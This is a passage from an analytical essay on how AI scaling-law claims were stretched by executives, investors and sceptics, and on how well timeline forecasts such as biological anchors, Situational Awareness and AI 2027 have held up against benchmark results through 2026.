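The last error is to treat a single chart as a law, as Nadella did with o1. Sceptics made much the same error in November 2024, when press reports that a few unreleased models had disappointed their developers led to headlines about scaling laws breaking down. None of the companies had published those models' losses, so outsiders could not tell whether loss had departed from the predicted curve.

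### How "doubling every six months" travelled

The six-month figure changed from speech to speech. In May 2024 Nadella told Microsoft's Build conference that scaling laws were driving an "intelligence revolution" as Moore's law had driven the information revolution. He said that Moore's law had doubled things every 15 to 18 months and that "these things" now doubled every six, but he did not specify what was doubling.

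In Berlin on 24 October 2024, Nadella gave a doubling time for performance. Moments later he gave the same doubling time for performance *per dollar per watt*, which can improve while performance stays the same. He explained that the figure combined compute, data and algorithms, so he was describing a time trend with many causes. The news site IT-Online included part of that explanation, but opened its report by saying that scaling laws had overtaken Moore's law and that the "power of technology" was doubling every six months.

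After the Ignite speech, Computer Weekly stated in the headline of *Microsoft Ignite* that AI *capabilities* double every six months. The article also misquoted the speech by moving "with AI" into the preceding sentence, which made it seem that AI had doubled every 18 months before speeding up. Channel Futures' *Nadella’s Ignite 2024 Keynote Sticks to Now-Familiar Hyperscaler Script* (2024) quoted the passage correctly, with the 18 months referring to Moore's law.

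Nadella gave no source for the figure at Ignite. It may originally have described training compute, which doubles every six months if it grows fourfold a year, roughly the rate Epoch AI gives. If so, applying the figure to performance makes a large difference, because under the Chinchilla formula, doubling compute at Gopher's scale lowers reducible loss by only about 10% and total loss by little more than 1%.

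Microsoft had an obvious interest in the claim. It sells cloud computing, and Nadella spent the rest of the speech on AI products such as Copilot, whose "Think Harder" feature runs on o1.

Skeptics of scaling also used the same speech. Analytics India Magazine reported Nadella's remark that scaling laws are only empirical observations. Writing in Fortune (2025), Marcus presented that remark as an early sign that scaling might have reached a wall, along with the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that models were hitting the same ceiling. Marcus also dated the speech to December, though Nadella gave it in November. Three months before the Fortune article, Marcus had quoted Nadella's line about a new scaling law in his own newsletter, so he knew that Nadella had not been announcing a wall.

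### From one chart to three laws

OpenAI published its two o1 charts in September 2024 without calling either curve a law. In October Noam Brown, a researcher who had worked on o1, spoke about the method at a TED AI conference in San Francisco. Platformer reported that Reuters quoted him in its November story about companies' difficulties with larger models. Nadella called the inference curve a new scaling law on 19 November, and by January it was one of the three scaling laws on Nvidia's slide. No formula for o1 was published in that time, so the curve had taken the name of a much better-tested relation while the evidence for it was still the original chart.

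Nvidia's own posts make its commercial interest plain. Briski wrote that inference scaling "will drive further demand for accelerated computing", which Nvidia sells. In a later post, from around the SC25 supercomputing conference in November 2025, Nvidia wrote that the three laws "explain the demand for GPUs". It also wrote there that doubling the data or parameters brings "leaps in accuracy", whereas Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the parameters cut loss by about 5%.

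Investors then used scaling laws to predict demand for chips. The investment firm Deepwater reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called scaling laws "empirical" and expected them to persist. It told its readers that demand for Nvidia's chips might therefore stay stronger than most people predicted. This doesn't necessarily follow, because demand also depends on whether buying more chips is profitable. Customers could keep buying them after the scaling curves flatten if AI makes money, or stop while the curves still hold because further gains cost too much.

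Other claims reached investors more directly. Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott said on a podcast by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital that scaling up models had not yet brought diminishing returns, according to the summary in *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*. Under the original laws, returns diminish from the start. Scott may have meant that models were still improving as the laws predicted, but an investor could easily hear something much more optimistic.

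In *The Fickleness of Scaling Laws*, the venture firm Compound complains that people have applied "bigger = better" to every conceivable domain, although very few teams outside language modelling have convincingly shown a scaling law at a scale that matters.

A sceptical claim may have spread on even weaker evidence. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* describes an article that went viral on Chinese social media in the summer of 2026, with headlines about OpenAI's collapse and a trillion dollars of wasted compute. As its final piece of evidence, the article cited a researcher's finding that a French model reaches a given level of grammatical ability 50 to 100 times more efficiently than an English one. The essay traces this claim to a reader's comment under a blog post. The comment appeared on the same day as the article and was not based on a paper. A peer-reviewed comparison from 2022 had found,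 or at least suggested, that French was slightly less efficient to train on. This case is less certain than the Microsoft and Nvidia ones because it rests on one essay's account, while the speakers' own words are on record in those cases.

### Is it harmless shorthand?

Marcus argues that "scaling" once meant predicting almost exactly how well a model would do from its data and compute, and now means only that a model will probably get better if developers keep adjusting something. He sees the new laws as a retreat, and says companies began to talk about three laws because the first was failing.

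Marcus is right that the newer curves have less evidence behind them. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, makes a similar complaint about reinforcement learning, which he thinks owes its prestige to pretraining. But Marcus overstates what the first law predicted. It predicted a model's loss, not how well the model would perform, and it did not predict the "exponential" gains he mentions. His evidence that the law was failing was the disappointing performance of unreleased models, which the law did not cover. The timing also fits his story only in part. OpenAI published its charts two months before the reports of trouble, so it did not come up with inference scaling in response to them, although the name "law" did catch on in the same weeks as the reports.

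In mid-2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in *So far, bigger and bigger language models have proven more and more capable* that scaling laws only quantify the fall in perplexity, while users care about new abilities, which follow no known law. They describe the laws accurately but go too far in calling perplexity "more or less irrelevant" to users, since models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities when they have the same perplexity.

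That December, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, found the evidence for inference scaling "laws" unconvincing. When outside researchers tried to reconstruct the o1 chart, its axis seemed to end at around 2,000 tokens, and o1 did not reason for longer when asked to. Their own work on repeated attempts at coding tasks showed that, with a slightly imperfect checker, performance could peak after about 10 attempts and then fall, because more attempts gave wrong answers more chances to pass the checker.

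Narayanan and colleagues were equally critical of the claim that scaling was dead, which they called premature. They advised readers to give less weight to insiders on either side. Ilya Sutskever, for example, had an incentive to promote scaling while OpenAI was raising money, and to play it down once his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had to compete with far less capital. A year later, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and the years from 2026 as an age of research (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). These incentives are a reason to ask for the data behind his claims, though they don't make him wrong.

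People who defend the loose use usually say that "scaling law" has become shorthand for "more compute still helps". In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, Beren (2026) writes that people often treat scaling laws as obvious in this sense. Beren agrees that the idea is true at some level and that the whole industry rests on it, but argues that it is not so simple in practice. The word "law" needn't mislead anyone, as Moore's law shows. In November 2024 TIME called the belief that bigger systems keep getting smarter a "rule of thumb", which is a better name for this idea than "scaling law".

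The defence that "scaling law" is shorthand for "more compute still helps" works for some statements but not others. Nadella's "new scaling law" can be read as "more inference compute also helps" with little loss of meaning. His claim of a six-month doubling can't be read that way, because it includes a rate. Neither can Altman's claim that spending arbitrary amounts of money brings predictable gains, because an investor can't tell from "more compute still helps" whether the next billion dollars will raise a score by one point or thirty. Under the same reading, the sceptics' headlines that "scaling laws break down" would mean that more compute no longer helps, and reports of smaller gains than expected were not evidence of that.

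## How do scaling claims enter forecasts of advanced AI?

Forecasters also have to decide how much capability an AI milestone requires. No scaling law specifies this, so they use time trends and judgement. Their milestones also differ, from an AI that can do all of a company's programming to one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so a later date doesn't always mean a more cautious forecaster.

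### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, drafted a report on when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, and then when a developer could afford it.

No curve linked compute to abilities of this kind, so Cotra used the human brain as evidence that some amount of computation is enough to produce them. She estimated that amount in six ways, which she called biological anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the computation all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. The genome anchor assumes a model that computes as fast as a brain but has only as many parameters as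 the human genome has bytes. The three neural network anchors assume the same speed, but with the number of parameters typical of a neural network running at that speed.

Cotra used a measured scaling law only in the genome and neural network anchors, to estimate how much training data a model of a given size needs. She then multiplied by the "effective horizon length", roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For the neural network anchors, she considered horizon lengths from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The resulting estimate could therefore be wrong by many orders of magnitude even if the scaling law is accurate, and Cotra named the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty.

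Cotra extended three trends to estimate when a developer could afford the compute. She projected that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Her combined result was a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

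A simpler calculation shows how much each part matters. It starts from the roughly 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and assumes that effective compute grows at one of two constant rates until it reaches Cotra's median for each anchor. Cotra expected growth of 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's later data imply 10.7-fold. Both rates come from Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The calculation leaves out Cotra's limits on spending and algorithmic progress, so it gives earlier dates than her model did.

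| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Compute needed (FLOP) | Year at 3.6-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 10^32 | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10% | 10^33 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 10^37 | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

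(Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low.)

For the same growth in compute, the choice of anchor moves the date by up to 23 years. Alexander argues that this choice hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and the middle one alone gives nearly the same answer. That is true of Cotra's median, but the choice still matters to a reader who has good reason to prefer a different anchor.

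Cotra's forecast erred most in its assumed rate of algorithmic progress, though most critics attacked its comparison with the brain. Cotra had warned, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She relied mainly on one study of image classifiers and assumed gains of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's later figure was about 200%. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model also allowed for AI speeding up AI research. Alexander reports that when John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into that version, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

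### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, called artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. By AGI he meant, roughly, AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast starts from the jump between GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, and GPT-4, which came four years later and which he compared to a smart high-school student. The abstract in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) then counts orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. Training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and algorithmic efficiency by about the same. Together they multiply effective compute by about ten each year, or 10,000 in four years. Aschenbrenner added gains from "unhobbling", which means removing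 obstacles that keep a model from using its abilities, for example by turning a chatbot into an agent. He therefore expected another jump of the same size by 2027.

The growth rates for compute and algorithms are time trends based on real data. Unhobbling has no unit, so its size in orders of magnitude is a matter of judgement. The weakest step is converting orders of magnitude to school ages. Aschenbrenner in effect drew a log-linear curve through a handful of models, with a child's age on the vertical axis. GPT-4 could pass exams that most high-school students would fail, but it couldn't finish a week-long school project by itself, so its position on that axis depends on which abilities you compare.

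Even if the growth rates are exactly right, the forecast date depends on how many jumps of this size AGI needs, which we can't work out from a scaling law. At four years a jump, the date is 2027 if AGI needs one jump, 2029 if it needs one and a half, and 2031 if it needs two.

Aschenbrenner defended the method by citing researchers who "trusted the trendlines" and correctly predicted the advances of the previous few years. Their success is a good reason to expect compute and algorithms to keep improving for a while, but it is weaker support for the claim that the next four orders of magnitude will be enough. Two months after the essay came out, Kannegieter (2024) also argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that its assumptions needed more scrutiny.

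### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI might take over AI research. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the calculations behind the scenario's dates. Its milestone is a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, with each copy working 30 times faster than its best engineer.

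One of their two methods extends METR's time horizon, using the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time.

| Step | Lifland | Jurkovic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | Measurement |
| Current doubling time | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | Judgement, from measured trends of 2.5 to 7.5 months |
| Chance that doublings get faster / stay the same / get slower | 45% / 45% / 10% | 40% / 50% / 10% | Mostly judgement |
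| Horizon that a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1.5 months | Judgement |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 4 months | Judgement, from price trends |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 1.2 months | Judgement |

The method also allows for AI speeding up the research. None of the steps is a scaling law, since the horizon grows with the date and not with compute. The two forecasters also disagree by a factor of 80 about how long the tasks must be. Lifland's 80% interval for that number runs from one month to 1,200 years. He thought an AI might need an enormous horizon on METR's scale before it could do the real job, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people it timed were not the world's best. He did not think testing a programmer would require a 1,200-year project.

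The other method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and predicts when models will match the best people on it. The forecasters then add the time they think it will take to close the remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps sum to about 42 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated about 75 months for the same gaps. Their model's median forecast was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland's, so most of the result comes from the forecasters' estimates of the gaps.

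### Same compute, different dates

Forecasts that use the horizon method depend most on a judgement about whether later doublings will be easier than earlier ones. There are two reasonable arguments that they will be. First, a person who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may require new skills. Second, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

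Suppose effective compute grows tenfold every year. The horizon starts at 15 minutes in March 2025, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, during which effective compute grows 2.4-fold. If the horizon is a power law of effective compute, every later doubling also needs 2.4 times as much and takes 4.5 months. If instead each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as Lifland and Jurkovic assumed in their faster case, then n doublings take

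4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months.

In their slower case, each doubling takes 10% longer. Jurkovic's requirement of 1.5 months is about 250 working hours, or 10 doublings from 15 minutes. Lifland's requirement of 10 years is about 20,000 working hours, or 16.3 doublings.

| How doublings change | 1.5-month tasks | 10-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10% less time | 2027 | 2028 |
| Each takes the same time | 2028 | 2031 |
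| Each takes 10% more time | 2031 | 2039 |

All six dates use the same forecast of effective compute. For 10-year tasks, changing only the assumed shape of the curve moves the date by 11 years. In the faster case, the required task length has little effect on the date, because the formula gives an infinite horizon after 45 months, at the end of 2028. These dates leave out the smaller adjustments and any speed-up from AI doing research, so they are not the forecasters' own dates.

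Published models can be just as sensitive to a single parameter. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier calculations with the AI Futures Model, in which AI ability depends on effective compute instead of the date. The model predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counts 33 parameters in this model. Changing only the parameter that controls whether doublings get easier can move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

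Kwa's own model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It relates effective compute directly to the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, with an S-shaped curve:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v(log E − log E₅₀)))

Here f is the share of tasks AI can do, E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly the share rises. Kwa thought that going from 50% to 73% would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, and described the inputs as basically "educated guesses". If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, roughly Kwa's starting rate, going from 50% to 99% takes 2.7 years at one end of that range and 7.5 years at the other. The full model also includes faster research as automation spreads and slower growth in compute later on. The spread of about five years is much smaller than the 21-year spread, which favours leaving out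 the horizon, but it still comes from a guess about how compute turns into useful work.

A forecaster can also keep the link to ability fixed and change the compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, and that algorithms improve only as fast as developers can run experiments. Since both horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive

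growth of horizon = c × growth of compute,

where c is a constant. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon, because algorithmic progress slows too. With OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, models reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The derivation requires the horizon to be a power law of effective compute, and Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training method was the same and only the amount of compute varied. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after they used the Chinchilla formula to correct for models that had too much or too little training text for their size. This is one of the few places where a timeline argument relies on a fitted scaling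 law. But the curve seemed to flatten at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive. Their model also excludes, by assumption, the scenario *AI 2027* is about, in which AI researchers speed up progress without more compute.

### The forecasts keep moving

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months, so readers can see how much of a change comes from data. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's newest measurements showed the time horizon doubling faster. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, this second change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months,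 and it was not based on any measurement of the required horizon.

In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the milestone, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The group now prefers the uplift method. In its simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the required uplift at 20, so uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

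If the assumed speed-up is 4 instead of 2, the wait falls to 13 months. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 in an April 2026 survey, though they may well have overestimated it. With a speed-up of 1.04, the low end of METR's experimental estimate, the wait is 44 months. METR thought its result was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Better experiments could narrow this gap, but nobody knows how to measure the horizon AI would need to replace a programming team.

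### Four drivers and an objection

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd made a less formal argument in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* He attributed recent progress to four drivers: pretraining, RL, inference compute and agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model carry out tasks with many steps. He mainly argued that all four would keep working until 2028, and concluded from this that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. After that, he argued, spending on compute and research could not keep growing at the same rate, so either AI would by then be sustaining its own progress or progress would slow.

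The evidence is much stronger for some of the four drivers than for others. Pretraining has a well-tested scaling law for loss, while scaffolding has no agreed input to measure. To forecast AGI from these drivers, Todd extended trends in what models could do, and he had to judge which trend to use. Todd (2026) explains in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between that pace and the slower earlier one. On METR's numbers from that time, a time horizon of 50 minutes would reach one month in mid-2027 if it doubled every three and a half months, and in the second half of 2029 if it doubled every seven.

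In October 2025, Toby Ord drew nearly the opposite conclusion from two of the same drivers, arguing that RL scales so poorly that people should expect AGI later. His argument combines two rough estimates. Each new GPT generation had used about 100 times more pretraining compute, and earlier estimates suggested that matching that gain with inference would take about 1,000 times more inference compute, or three tenfold increases. Ord estimated from the o1 charts that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference. Matching one GPT generation would therefore take six, or a million times more RL compute, which he considered out of reach.

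If RL compute grows fourfold a year, a millionfold increase takes ten years. If a better training recipe made the RL curve as steep as the inference curve, the same improvement would take only a thousandfold increase, or five years. Half of the ten years therefore depends on the slope that Ord read off the o1 charts. Ord's figure also doesn't account for progress from better algorithms, so it supports the narrower conclusion that *compute alone* would contribute less than people expected.

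The objection exposes a weakness in Todd's list. If RL helps mainly by making longer reasoning worthwhile, as Ord argued, two of the four drivers overlap, and a forecaster who projects them separately may count some gains twice. Todd's argument still holds as long as the combined trend continues, because it doesn't depend on which driver produced the gains. It requires only that the drivers not all fail at once, which hasn't happened so far.

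### Why build explicit models?

Many of these forecasters admit how much they are guessing. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. When critics accused the AI Futures Project of just extending straight lines, the group replied in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that such a line is "a great place for a forecast to start".

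The main defence of written models is that everyone who plans for the future of AI makes assumptions about timing, and a written model lets other people find the bad ones. They can't do this with an executive's feeling that AGI is close or a sceptic's feeling that it is far away. Crox, for example, corrected Davidson's growth rates and reran the model, and Kwa found the one parameter that moved a date by 21 years.

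Holden Karnofsky defends Cotra's work differently in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms but still finds the method useful because it can help rule out extreme views, even if it can't pick a year. The range from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP suits that purpose, though even the bounds depend on the growth rates. Cotra's model assigned less than 10% probability to dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026.

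Alexander relays one explanation for that from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Cotra had used single values for important quantities such as algorithmic progress, so her final probabilities left out much of the uncertainty about them. Even a simulation with thousands of runs varies only the quantities its author thought to vary. Errors are easier to find in an explicit model than in unstated intuition, but a smooth probability curve can make guesses look more like measurements than they are.

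### Do the caveats survive?

Specialist summaries of Cotra's report tend to keep its caveats. Epoch AI lists the report's limits and questions whether compute is the main bottleneck. In his summary for general readers on Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls the method the most informative forecast he has found, "with some caveats". Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* repeats Cotra's probabilities for several dates instead of one, and points out that a report its publisher called "informal" was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

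News coverage can be much less careful. Briefly's *Forecast*, an aggregator's copy of a news story about the AI Futures Model, carries the headline "AI won't replace human devs for at least 5 years". It reports that AI "will reach" the level of a superhuman coder by February 2032, though it also quotes the researchers saying the future is uncertain. That date was a median, which means about even odds of an earlier arrival, but the headline presents it as a minimum. Lifland, who had one of the later medians in the group, then put the chance of fully automated coding by mid-2027 at 10%. This is one story, and nobody seems to have checked how often reporters make this mistake.

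The forecasters added to the confusion by putting a year in the title of *AI 2027*. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that adding detail makes any story less likely to come true. When the scenario came out, Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030. A reader who knew only the title could easily have mistaken his later forecasts for a retreat from 2027.

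After several such articles, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, tried to correct the most common misunderstandings. They also changed their website to show Kokotajlo's numbers by default instead of Lifland's. The model was the same, but visitors who looked only at the headline date now saw an earlier one.

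## How accurate have forecasts based on scaling claims been?

Many AI forecasts made between 2022 and early 2026 can now be checked, and most underestimated progress. In October 2026 Todd scored his own predictions alongside those of several other groups. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better but still underestimated it, and the overestimates came mostly from leaders of AI companies.

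Hardly any of these forecasts came from a fitted scaling law, so the scores show who was right but not whether loose scaling claims contributed to the mistakes.

### The scores

Much of the data comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the survey collects numerical forecasts from superforecasters, the public and 339 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* adds the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

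Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers an AI Digest survey that 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, answered around the start of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters.

| Question | Who forecast, and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey, around the start of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
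| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | LEAP experts, summer 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd, 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | LEAP experts, summer 2025 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | Todd, 2025 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% |
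| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 |
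| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| Events in *AI 2027* | Its authors, April 2025 | The scenario's dates | 70–90% of the predicted speed |

Todd's worst miss may be partly due to a mix-up of dates. Respondents to LEAP's first survey forecast the best FrontierMath score by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031, not by the end of 2026. If his 32% came from that survey, it was probably for the start of 2026 and would have been 9 points too low instead of 62. His forecast of 97% for 2030 was still years too late.

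The experts' near-term forecasts were also much better than their long-term ones. The median expert gave a range of 23% to 41% for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, meant to contain the outcome half the time, and the actual score fell within it. The range for the end of 2030 was 52% to 93%, but the score passed 93% more than four years before that date.

Todd writes that most forecasters expected AI to reach a time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. On 8 May, while LEAP was still collecting survey answers, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already just above the public's median forecast for December (3 hours) and just below the medians of the experts (3.4 hours) and superforecasters (3.5 hours).

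The estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027* comes from the group that wrote it. At that pace, an event predicted to be two years away would take 27 to 34 months. But some things moved faster than predicted. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

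### Twenty-eight years early

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose those seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, and the Riemann hypothesis as since solved with substantial help from AI. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that a computer has checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

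The date of 2054 depends partly on statistical choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that in earlier rounds of the survey, each researcher gave a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves, and both steps involve judgement. Different choices could have moved the median, though probably not by 28 years.

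The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered a LEAP survey in August and September 2025 that included a similar question. The median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027. VentureBeat points out that people still supplied the initial strategies for recent results, but LEAP's question also counted substantial help.

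Events with a 20% chance do happen, so a probability forecast can't be graded as simply right or wrong. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. On this event, the median LEAP expert scores (1 − 0.20)² = 0.64 and Todd scores 0.86.

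Bad luck is a less likely explanation when forecasts miss on several questions. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to what AI achieved on three benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad. If the four results were independent, the chance of all of them would be about 1 in 32,000. They were far from independent, because they all depended on language models improving quickly. But even if one cause produced all four, the chance can't be higher than 2.3%, the probability given to the least likely result, so the superforecasters' probabilities were almost certainly too low.

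Only written, dated forecasts can be checked this way. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He now meets people who insist that nobody ever denied AI could do such things, although they had denied it themselves. One exchange on record is from July 2025, when Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted this kind of progress. According to Todd, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

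### The predicted stall

In late 2024, reports of disappointing unreleased models led some writers to conclude that scaling had stopped working. OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?* reproduces part of an essay from that November in which Marcus argued that the new models "aren't as powerful as the putative laws were predicting". The passage also quotes Sam Altman comparing the discovery of scaling laws to finding "a new square in the periodic table". Both men treated a curve for loss as a law about AI in general.

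Marcus gave no number or date in that passage, so nobody can grade it as a forecast. But the case for a stall depended on several claims, and there is now evidence for each.

| Claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pretraining gains had slowed | True at OpenAI until early 2026. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5 |
| Pretraining had stopped following its scaling law | Unknown, because OpenAI's chart shows dates instead of training compute |
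| AI would therefore improve much more slowly | False. The best FrontierMath score was 2% shortly before OpenAI announced o3, 40.7% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |

Mowshowitz concludes from the chart that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Raschka takes the chart as support for his 2025 view that pretraining was boring but had not reached a plateau. They are partly describing different periods on the chart. Mowshowitz's reading fits the flat years better, while the drop in 2026 supports Raschka's expectation that pretraining could still produce gains.

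A correct observation about pretraining could lead to a wrong forecast about AI. Suppose a model's score rises by 15 points a year, 10 from better pretraining and 5 from reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning. Pretraining then stops improving, but the yearly gains from RL and longer reasoning triple because developers have just learned how to get them, so the score still rises by 15 points a year. A forecaster who watches only pretraining would expect no progress, and one who assumes the other gains stay at 5 points a year would expect a third of the actual progress.

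Something like this seems to have happened among LEAP's experts in the summer of 2025. Those with low forecasts for FrontierMath often doubted that more inference compute could overcome the limits of current models. One argued that scores would improve slowly because there was too little high-quality mathematics written by people. This shortage is a reasonable worry for pretraining, but RL needs only problems with checkable answers, as several experts with high forecasts correctly pointed out.

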